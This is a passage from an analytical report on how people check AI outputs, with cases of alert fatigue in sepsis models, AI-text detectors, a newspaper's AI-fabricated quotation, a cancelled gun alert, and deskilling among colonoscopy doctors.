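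Software can make its output quicker to check by pointing to the source. *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an AI tool at the publisher Reach that found a local story on page 33 of a 35-page planning document. An editor can confirm such a find by reading one page, but would need much longer to confirm that the other 34 contain nothing newsworthy.

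Another option is to have a machine check first. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one AI model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 new articles a day, and a second model reviews the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. This removes errors with little effort, but it also makes the journalist's own check less valuable, and the remaining errors are ones the second model has already missed.

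### Alerts that are usually false

When an AI raises an alarm, a person has to find out whether the alarm is true. Alert fatigue is a declining response to warnings after many have proved false or unimportant. A good measure of the conditions that produce it is positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true:

positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

If 2% of 10,000 patients have a condition, an alarm with 80% sensitivity catches 160 of the 200 who are ill. With 90% specificity, it also sounds for 980 of the 9,800 who are not. Only 160 of its 1,140 alerts, or about 14%, are true. The table shows how changing one figure at a time affects this share.

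| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| **Sensitivity rises to 100%** | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| **Specificity rises to 95%** | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| **Specificity rises to 99%** | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| **Prevalence rises to 10%** | 800 | 900 | 47% |

When a condition is rare, nearly all of an alarm's alerts can concern patients who don't have it, even if the alarm catches every patient who does. Staff may therefore tolerate an alarm on a ward where the condition is common but find the same alarm maddening on one where it is rare.

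A low predictive value does not by itself justify ignoring alerts. If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, the nurse in the original example spends about 36 minutes for every true case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, so finding a case is well worth 36 minutes. A nurse who ignores the alerts may not have that much time, or may have stopped noticing the alarm. She may also have learned that even the true alerts concern patients doctors are already treating.

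### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it performed substantially worse than Epic had reported. Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the study's researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

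The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. As Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a hospital. They can, however, notice when there are too many alerts. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained about the number. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct, though even correct alerts take up staff time.

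Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the general version on 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston. AUC in the table is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

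| | Version 1 (2021 study) | Version 2, four health systems | Version 2, Boston area |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.86 |
| **Sensitivity** | 33% | 60% | 62% |
| **Specificity** | 83% | 83–96% | 87.6% |
| **Flagged patients who developed sepsis** | 12% | 13–26% | 14.5% |

Wong and colleagues chose the 60% sensitivity level so that they could compare the sites. Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four sites, but most of the patients it flagged still did not develop sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, and 95 were using version 2.

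The figures in the table count each patient once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues, who looked eight hours ahead, found 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after the first. In the four health systems, muting for eight hours would have substantially reduced the number of alerts without making them more accurate. In the Boston data, this muting lowered the AUC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alert silences later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

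Neither study recorded how clinicians responded to the alerts. The studies show that the usual trigger for alert fatigue is present, but almost the only evidence of fatigue itself is the Michigan nurses' complaints.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

Even people who keep looking miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of an American hospital over nine months, slowly enough that about 1% of all cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work.

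This differs from the fading attention of an operator watching a dial, because radiologists can look at a mammogram for as long as they like. People searching for something rare seem to need more evidence before reporting it, and they give up sooner. That is often sensible, since an ambiguous shadow is less likely to be cancer when cancer is rare. It also tends to reduce false alarms, although the reduction here, from 27% to 20%, could be due to chance. The readings in the second session had no consequences for patients, so rarity was not the only difference between the two settings.

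Laboratory evidence supports the same explanation. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment in which people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the pictures, and up to 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security, found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

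For someone reviewing an AI's work, the rare target is the AI's error, which becomes rarer as the AI improves. None of these experiments tested that situation, but the checking rule shows how a similar drop in detection would affect the value of checking. Radiologists in the hospital caught 70% of the cancers, about four-fifths of the 88% they caught in the special session. If the office worker's catch rate fell by the same proportion when errors became rare, it would drop from 60% to 48%, and a check at a 1% error rate would save less than half a minute. Improving the AI would then weaken the case for checking, both by leaving fewer errors to find and by making people worse at finding them.

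An AI that flags nothing may further discourage people from searching, as it seems to have done in an eye-tracking study of British breast-screening readers. But spending less time looking did not always do harm. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the readers also spent less time on areas the AI had wrongly marked and still judged them well.

### What happens when reporting an error takes work

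Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied the cost of disagreeing with an AI directly. They showed 2,784 American online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves. They randomly varied three conditions:

- Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.
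- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Workers who had to enter the right figure marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

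The extra work therefore made people less likely to object, whether or not they had reason to. In this experiment, the effects of missing more errors and making fewer needless corrections roughly cancelled out. They would not cancel out in a hospital where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction. A hospital that makes doctors justify in writing each decision to override the AI, but not each decision to accept its advice, may discourage the corrections it most needs.

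Neither the first three figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The bonus was a weak test of incentives, though. An average worker's chance of winning was one in ten, so the offer was worth about 7.5 pence on top of £1.95 for the task. Beck and colleagues also suspect that the workers were already doing their best. Money cannot help much if people lack the knowledge to recognise an error, and the catch rates for different kinds of error suggest that many did:

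| Error in the AI's figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| **Mistyped number** | 82% |
| **Figure from the wrong year or category** | about 77% |
| **Figure that broke the rules for what counts** | 31% |

A single catch rate for all types of error can thus be misleading. A newsroom that finds nearly every misspelt name in its AI drafts may still miss most of the misleading comparisons.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus. Workers who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked AI missed more errors. Fewer than half the workers had taken the survey, and attitudes were not randomly assigned, so scepticism may not have caused the better performance. The experiment was also short, and more than half of the figures that counted were wrong, so it offers little evidence about people who review hundreds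 of outputs a day and seldom find an error.

### Pressure to produce

Under the checking rule, people choose whether to spend two minutes on a check, but in many workplaces managers expect so much work that people don't have that choice.

The business news site Quartz is an extreme case in journalism. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, an investigation for the trade publication Press Gazette, Waugh (2026) counted at least 52 articles under one reporter's name on 8 October 2026 and estimated the reporter's output at around 20,000 words a day. Most of the site's content was rewritten from other sources. In a ten-hour day, 52 articles leave under 12 minutes each for choosing a subject, producing the text and checking it. The reporter could read every article once, since 20,000 words take perhaps an hour and a half, but could hardly compare each with its sources.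 By comparison, all the reporters at Bergens Tidende together publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day.

Hobson (2026) cautions in *Quartz after the obituary* that the number of articles is a poor guide to their accuracy, and that the AI-detection software used in the investigation cannot prove how anyone wrote them. The case is evidence that little time was available for checking, but it does not establish how many errors got through. Productivity figures need similar care. Abu-Fadel reports that The Independent considers editors who use its AI tools six times as productive in economic terms, which could mean more articles in the same hours or more revenue per article. If it meant six times as many articles in the same hours, the time for each would fall by five-sixths.

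Teachers have a different problem, because checking a mark properly takes nearly as long as giving one. A teacher who spends ten minutes marking each of 150 essays needs 25 hours. If she instead spends two minutes checking each AI-suggested mark, she needs five. But she can't read a 1,000-word essay carefully in two minutes, so she can only judge whether the mark looks plausible. The reporter in Bergen can check a summary quickly because he wrote the story, whereas the teacher has not yet read the essay. Reading every essay closely would take up most of the 20 hours she saved.

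The most serious allegations concern military targeting. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Anonymous intelligence officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and described pressure from superiors to find more targets. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the required criteria.

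In February 2025 the Associated Press reported another Israeli intelligence officer's account. He said that a system had wrongly flagged people as potential militants because their names were on a list of students taking school exams, and that he had caught the mistake. He also worried that young officers under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions. These accounts are anonymous and the military disputes them, so they cannot establish how long a typical review took, but they describe one check that could catch almost nothing and another that caught a mistake.

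If the account of 20-second reviews is accurate, the checking rule cannot justify them. When the error rate is 10% and a mistake could kill someone, even a long check is worthwhile, and confirming that a target is male does not show whether the system has identified the wrong man. These officers would have been cutting checks short because of the demand for targets and because other people bore the harm, even though errors were common and lethal. The office in the earlier example stopped checking because errors had become rare and did little harm.

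A manager who discovers that staff are missing an AI's errors could find out which of these causes is responsible by planting known errors in ordinary cases, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers. The planted errors would have to be removed before they did harm. If people catch more when they have fewer cases to review, the workload is at least part of the cause. If they catch more only when errors become frequent, more time will not solve the problem. If they miss the same errors under every condition, they probably don't know enough to recognise them.

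## Outputs taken to mean something they do not

Professionals who know their subject can still misunderstand an AI's output and take it as the answer to a different question. For example, a doctor who knows her field well and has plenty of time can decide badly if she misunderstands what a number on her screen measures.

People can misread an output because the system predicts a stand-in measure, something measurable used in place of what the professional cares about. They can also misread it because information about its origin, uncertainty or status is lost as it passes from one person or tool to the next. For example, a guess may then look like a finding, or a cancelled warning may look as if it is still in force.

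### Health spending in place of health need

A well-known example of a stand-in measure comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For other patients above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

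The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker people usually cost more, but American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients have worse access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

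Average spending would not have revealed the problem to the hospital. Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients, but they also cost 12% more, so they did not look neglected. Testing the software's predictions against actual spending would not have revealed the problem either. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) says of this case that predicting a recorded target well does not establish that the target represents what people meant to measure.

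Replacing cost with illness still leaves a proxy, because hospitals want to help the patients who will benefit most. They assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, but a very ill patient would score highly on any measure of need even if an extra nurse could do little for them.

Later research has mostly tried to choose better targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a statistic for comparing possible targets before anyone relies on them. Among patients classed as high-risk, the statistic showed a clear difference between Black and White patients when the target was total cost, but no significant difference when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Differences remained among lower-risk patients.

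Even a recorded diagnosis can be a poor stand-in for disease, because people who have never been tested have no diagnosis to record. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared two models that each selected 10% of participants for a diabetes test, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on blood measurements. Among non-white participants with unrecorded diabetes, the first model found 32% and the second 89%, while the results for white participants did not change. The second model selected 74% of non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the first. Only about 3% of those it selected had diabetes, so the gain came from testing more people in a group where unrecorded diabetes was more common, not from identifying them more precisely.

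*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, recommends checking whether a system's scores rank patients in roughly the same order as a separate measure of clinical need. A clinician must be able to defend that measure, and it must not be derived from what the system learned to predict. If the hospital has no such measure, the framework treats the result as informative only. This is sensible, but it gives little help to a hospital that chose cost because it had no better measure of need.

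### What an AI-text detector measures

Universities use detectors to find essays written by AI. One Australian paramedicine student received a report in which software had highlighted 84% of his essay as AI-written. That figure is the share of the text that the software classified as AI-written, but it is easy to misread as an 84% chance that he cheated. It does not show whether AI actually wrote the text or whether the course rules forbade it.

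Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a hypothetical detector that flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones. Suppose also that half the students who used AI had permission.

| | AI wrote 10% of essays | AI wrote 2% of essays |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-written essays flagged** | 800 | 160 |
| **Human-written essays flagged** | 90 | 98 |
| **Share of flagged essays that AI wrote** | 90% | 62% |
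| **Share of flagged essays that broke the rules** | 45% | 31% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns and wrongly flags only one honest writer in a hundred, but more than half the students it flags in each column have done nothing wrong. A university that treated every flag as proof would punish 490 innocent students in one case and 178 in the other.

The true share of AI-written essays is hard to measure. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, classified 10% of Australian submissions as more than 80% AI-written. That figure comes from the company's own system, so it includes any false positives and leaves out whatever the detector missed.

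According to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The documents indicated that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's AI report alone, although Turnitin warned that the report should not be the sole basis for action against a student. When a paramedic student asked for more evidence, he received a copy of his essay without the report's highlighting. A nursing student waited six months to be cleared. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job.

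The university called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. The proportion dismissed is not the detector's error rate, because some referrals had other grounds and an investigation can wrongly clear a student or wrongly find against one. The reporting shows that students had to defend themselves against a percentage score from the detector. Investigators asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

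### Ratings of people as likely militants

Some military systems reportedly score people on how likely they are to be militants. At best, such a score measures how closely a person's records, such as phone contacts or movements, resemble those of people whom analysts have already labelled as militants. Relatives, neighbours and aid workers may have similar records, so a high score does not show that the person is a militant. It also does not show that the earlier labels were right, that the person is the one now carrying the phone, or that the law permits an attack on that person.

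An error rate for such a system can also be misread. "Wrong in 10% of cases" could mean that 10% of the people it flags are not militants, or that it misclassifies 10% of militants and 10% of everyone else. In the second case, if a hypothetical population of a million adults included 20,000 militants, the system would flag 18,000 militants and 98,000 other people, and 84% of its flags would be wrong. An officer who hears only "90% accurate" cannot tell which meaning applies.

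The diabetes researchers could check their models against blood tests. An army has no such test for membership of an armed group, and after a strike it may never learn whom it killed. This makes it harder to discover that a score measures the wrong thing, and spending longer reviewing the score itself would not reveal it.

### A summary printed as a quotation

An output can also be adequate for one purpose but false when somebody uses it for another. On 14 April 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as having called politicians who had changed parties "turncoats" in a March speech. The quotation stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The newspaper then replaced it with words from an April speech. In an editors' note reproduced by Willison (2026),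 the newspaper said that the remark was an AI-generated summary of his views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked it.

The AI tool had already put quotation marks around a summary of the politician's views when the reporter saw it, so a rough account of what he thought appeared to be his exact words. A reporter who knew Canadian politics well might have found the remark in character, and might have accepted it after checking that it fairly represented his views. She would have had to check the speech itself to find out that he had not said it.

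Losing track of who said something can be harder to notice than an invented quotation. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), a press ethics column, describes how a tool at the publisher McClatchy rewrote the Sacramento Bee's reporting on sexual assault allegations against a congressman and conflated different women's experiences in one sentence. Reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake, although their knowledge should have made it easy to check. A McClatchy executive said that an editor couldn't tell which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement, and that the newspaper changed the article shortly after publication. Each statement may have been in the reporters' notes, so anyone checking only whether somebody had said it could easily miss the error.

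### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that searches school camera footage for guns flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

- 7:04 p.m.: the system, made by the company Omnilert, issued an alert.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
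- 7:17 p.m.: the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: the first police officer arrived.

Police drew their guns on the student. He and three friends allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that officers also handcuffed and searched them.

The reviewers had corrected the AI's mistake within two minutes, but the principal did not know. She had received the alert by text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal had tried to reach safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police. According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, an account by the students' lawyers, she sent the school's officer a screenshot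 of the original alert. A screenshot does not update, so it could not show that the alert was no longer active.

The district sent alerts to its central safety officials for a decision, but to principals, including her, only "for awareness purposes". Fifteen people received this alert. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

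How much an alert means depends heavily on how many people have checked it. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than four in every 10,000 flagged objects required notifying the police. According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability of a gun in the Kenwood case. That score means a nine-in-ten chance of a gun only if about nine in ten objects with the same score turned out to be guns.

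The lawsuit's allegation that more than 99% of alerts were false positives is a similar misreading of the inspector general's figures. Matthews points out that some of the alerts that did not require police involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

### False notes in a patient's record

In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the error to a summary in his medical record that an AI tool called Annie had generated. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary recorded chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with drug doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

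A National Health Service (NHS) representative said that a member of staff had spotted and corrected the mistake, but was distracted and saved the original version. The practice's procedure required a person to review every document before filing it, so anyone who later opened the record could reasonably assume that someone had approved the summary. The entry was labelled as AI-generated, but a screening service that received only the diagnosis would not have seen the label. Nolan describes the link between the summary and the invitation as presumed rather than proved. The error was discovered when a nurse questioned the diagnosis and asked the patient about it.

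Such errors could spread further as more tools read and write the same records. In August 2026 The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reported a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England about "scribes", tools that listen to consultations and write the notes. Of the 27 scribes in use in England, one had replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* describes a tool that extracts diagnoses and test results from records to help write hospital discharge letters. If a scribe recorded the wrong drug and a discharge tool repeated it, a family doctor would find the same drug in two documents and might take the second as confirmation of the first.

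### Why this is not automation bias

Automation bias concerns how much weight people give an output, but someone who misreads an output may still give it the weight that her interpretation would justify. For example, a doctor deciding whether a patient above the 55th percentile needs extra help may treat the score as one sign of illness among several and combine it sensibly with what she knows of the patient. If the score is low because the patient struggled to get care and little was spent on them, her conclusion will still be too optimistic. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known a low score could have this cause.

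She needs to know which patients' illness the score understates, and why. General scepticism about AI would not solve her problem. If she gave every score half as much weight, the scores would do less harm, but they would still push Black patients below equally ill White ones.

The false diabetes record is an even clearer case, because the person who reviewed the summary rejected it. In Baltimore County, too, the officials responsible for the decision overruled the AI. The principal may have trusted the alert too readily when she looked at the image, but it is reasonable to report a gun when one believes the alert is active. Telling people what the output really means can separate misreading from automation bias. People who misread the output can be expected to change their decision, whereas those with automation bias may continue to follow it against evidence they can see.

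### One mechanism or two?

These examples can reasonably be treated as a single mechanism, because in each one somebody takes the answer to one question as the answer to another, and a clearer label might have helped. If the hospital software had displayed "predicted spending" instead of a risk score, a doctor might have wondered why a patient with five illnesses was expected to cost so little. The word "cancelled" stamped across the image might have stopped the principal, and the label "summary, not his words" might have stopped the reporter.

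But the two kinds of error have different triggers and follow different patterns. A stand-in measure is wrong from the moment somebody chooses it, and its errors recur wherever it diverges from the real target, as it does for patients with poor access to care. Errors from lost status begin only after the system has produced its output, and they depend on where that output goes next. They disappear when somebody returns to the source, whether that is the politician's speech, the cancellation notice or the hospital's letter, whereas returning to the original cost prediction would not reveal the errors of a stand-in measure.

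The remedies for one problem don't work well for the other either. Training the gun detector on a better target might have prevented the alert, but the principal still would not have known that an alert had been cancelled. Perfectly recording the source of each cost prediction would not have changed who qualified above the 97th percentile, because selection there was automatic and nobody had to read the label. It is therefore better to treat these as two mechanisms that share a last step. The evidence that changing the target helps with stand-in measures comes from healthcare, so grouping them as one mechanism across healthcare, education and defence is provisional.

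The output of an AI-text detector can be misread in two ways at once. Staff can mistake the percentage, which is only a proxy for cheating, for a measure of cheating itself, and a disciplinary committee can treat a flag meant to prompt a review as evidence. The University of Melbourne says that a detector report alone is not enough to support an allegation, but interviews by the student magazine Farrago suggest that staff often do not clearly distinguish a flag from evidence.

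Australian Catholic University (ACU) turned off its AI detector in March 2025. The notice announcing this (ACU, 2025) referred staff to guides on features of AI writing to consider when reporting a student. A lecturer's sense of what AI writing sounds like is also only a proxy for cheating, and its error rate is unknown. Six months later, according to Bergin, students were still complaining online about accusations. One wrote that they had supposedly used AI to create a patient's heart rate, and asked how else to write one.

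## Loss of skill, and skill never acquired

Understanding an AI's output is little help to someone who cannot judge whether it is right. Most of the doctors, editors and officers in the cases so far probably learned their work before AI arrived, so they could compare its output with their own judgement. Years of working with AI could weaken that judgement, and people who start their careers with AI may never develop it.

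Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. Both are easy to confuse with a temporary drop in effort, in which a person still has the skill but does not fully use it while the AI is there. For example, a radiologist might search less carefully because she expects the software to catch what she misses. If the hospital removes the software, she may search as well as she did before.

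Any of these leaves the person worse at catching the AI's errors, but ordinary performance figures may barely change. In the earlier calculation, a team with a 95% accurate AI was right in about 918 of 1,000 cases when the person corrected 30% of the AI's errors. If that fell to 15%, the team would still be right in 910. The person would correct half as many of the AI's errors, yet the team's accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. A rule that overseers must stay competent therefore means little unless somebody separately measures how well they catch the AI's errors.

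### How to tell them apart

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what people produce with AI from what they can do without it. AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but contain only the first. To measure the second, researchers have to take the AI away and test people, ideally after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. Tests at different times would give different results depending on what had happened:

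| | Before AI | AI-free work while AI is in regular use | After AI is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deskilling** | Good | Worse | Still worse, until practice restores the skill |
| **Never-skilling** | Poor | Improves less than it would have without AI | Still behind |
| **Temporary drop in effort** | Good | Worse | Good again |

The tests also need a comparison group that works without AI over the same months. Trainees usually improve anyway, so a trainee's rise from 30% to 35% is a poor result if colleagues working without AI reached 45%. Experienced people's results can also change because they see different patients or have more work. Offering a reward for doing well on an AI-free test can help distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, since only people who had merely stopped trying should recover at once.

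### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it.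 In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means doctors found something less often than before.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Review of records from three months before and three months after AI arrived | Planned trial with three phases in a fixed order |
| **Doctors** | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies | 13, of whom 6 had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and 7 had done 100 to 1,000 |
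| **Colonoscopies** | 1,443 without AI | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
| **When the later unassisted examinations took place** | On AI-free days, with AI in use on other days | After the AI was gone |
| **What counted as a find** | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| **Unassisted rate, before and after** | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
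| **Odds ratio (95% confidence interval)** | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12). Inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| **Comparison group of doctors without AI** | None | None |

The Polish drop is large, but the mix of patients may have changed as well as the doctors' skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. They had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they look for growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed in other ways.

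Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. They may have lost some skill and the AI made up for part of the loss, but the later patients may also simply have had fewer adenomas.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that genuine skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in the number of advanced adenomas found. This objection is weaker than it looks, because doctors found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in either period, and the confidence interval is wide enough to allow a rise or fall of nearly half.

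In Norway, the AI raised inexperienced doctors' rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it, but had no significant effect on experienced doctors. After the AI was gone, neither group's rate differed significantly from where it had started. The inexperienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% is weak evidence that they learned from the AI, because most of the rise came from a change in who did the examinations. Three of those with the lowest rates did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. If all seven doctors had kept their original rates, the group's rate would still have been 35.8%.

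### What could reconcile the two results

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial to detect a gain of five percentage points, so it could easily miss a small loss. The two confidence intervals for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. Both studies are therefore compatible with a loss of roughly two to five points for a doctor who starts at 28.3%, though neither establishes it.

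The doctors' exposure to AI also differed. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations in months when they used AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study found a drop in effort rather than a loss of skill. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had not measurably benefited from the AI. Perhaps they had never relied on it, in which case removing it would have made little difference.

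The outcome measure may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT-Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) describes trials in which AI mostly helped doctors find small, low-risk growths. If doctors who get used to AI become worse mainly at spotting these, the loss would show up in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one, which excludes growths under 5 mm.

In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who expect the AI to point out growths may watch each frame less closely and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. The adenoma detection rate would not capture an improvement in those decisions.

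Longer studies are hard to interpret because doctors can improve for many reasons over several years, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study in which unassisted detection did not decline over three years of AI use. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this result a "reassuring signal". Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal too, meaning a finding that suggests a hypothesis without confirming it, and Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work similarly.

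They call for randomised trials. The most informative trial would randomly assign doctors, as well as patients, to AI or no AI. It would then test both groups of doctors on AI-free days and again after AI was withdrawn, counting small and large growths separately.

### Practice that does not teach

Schools are a better place to study never-skilling, because pupils are there to acquire skills and take exams without help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints but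 withheld the answer.

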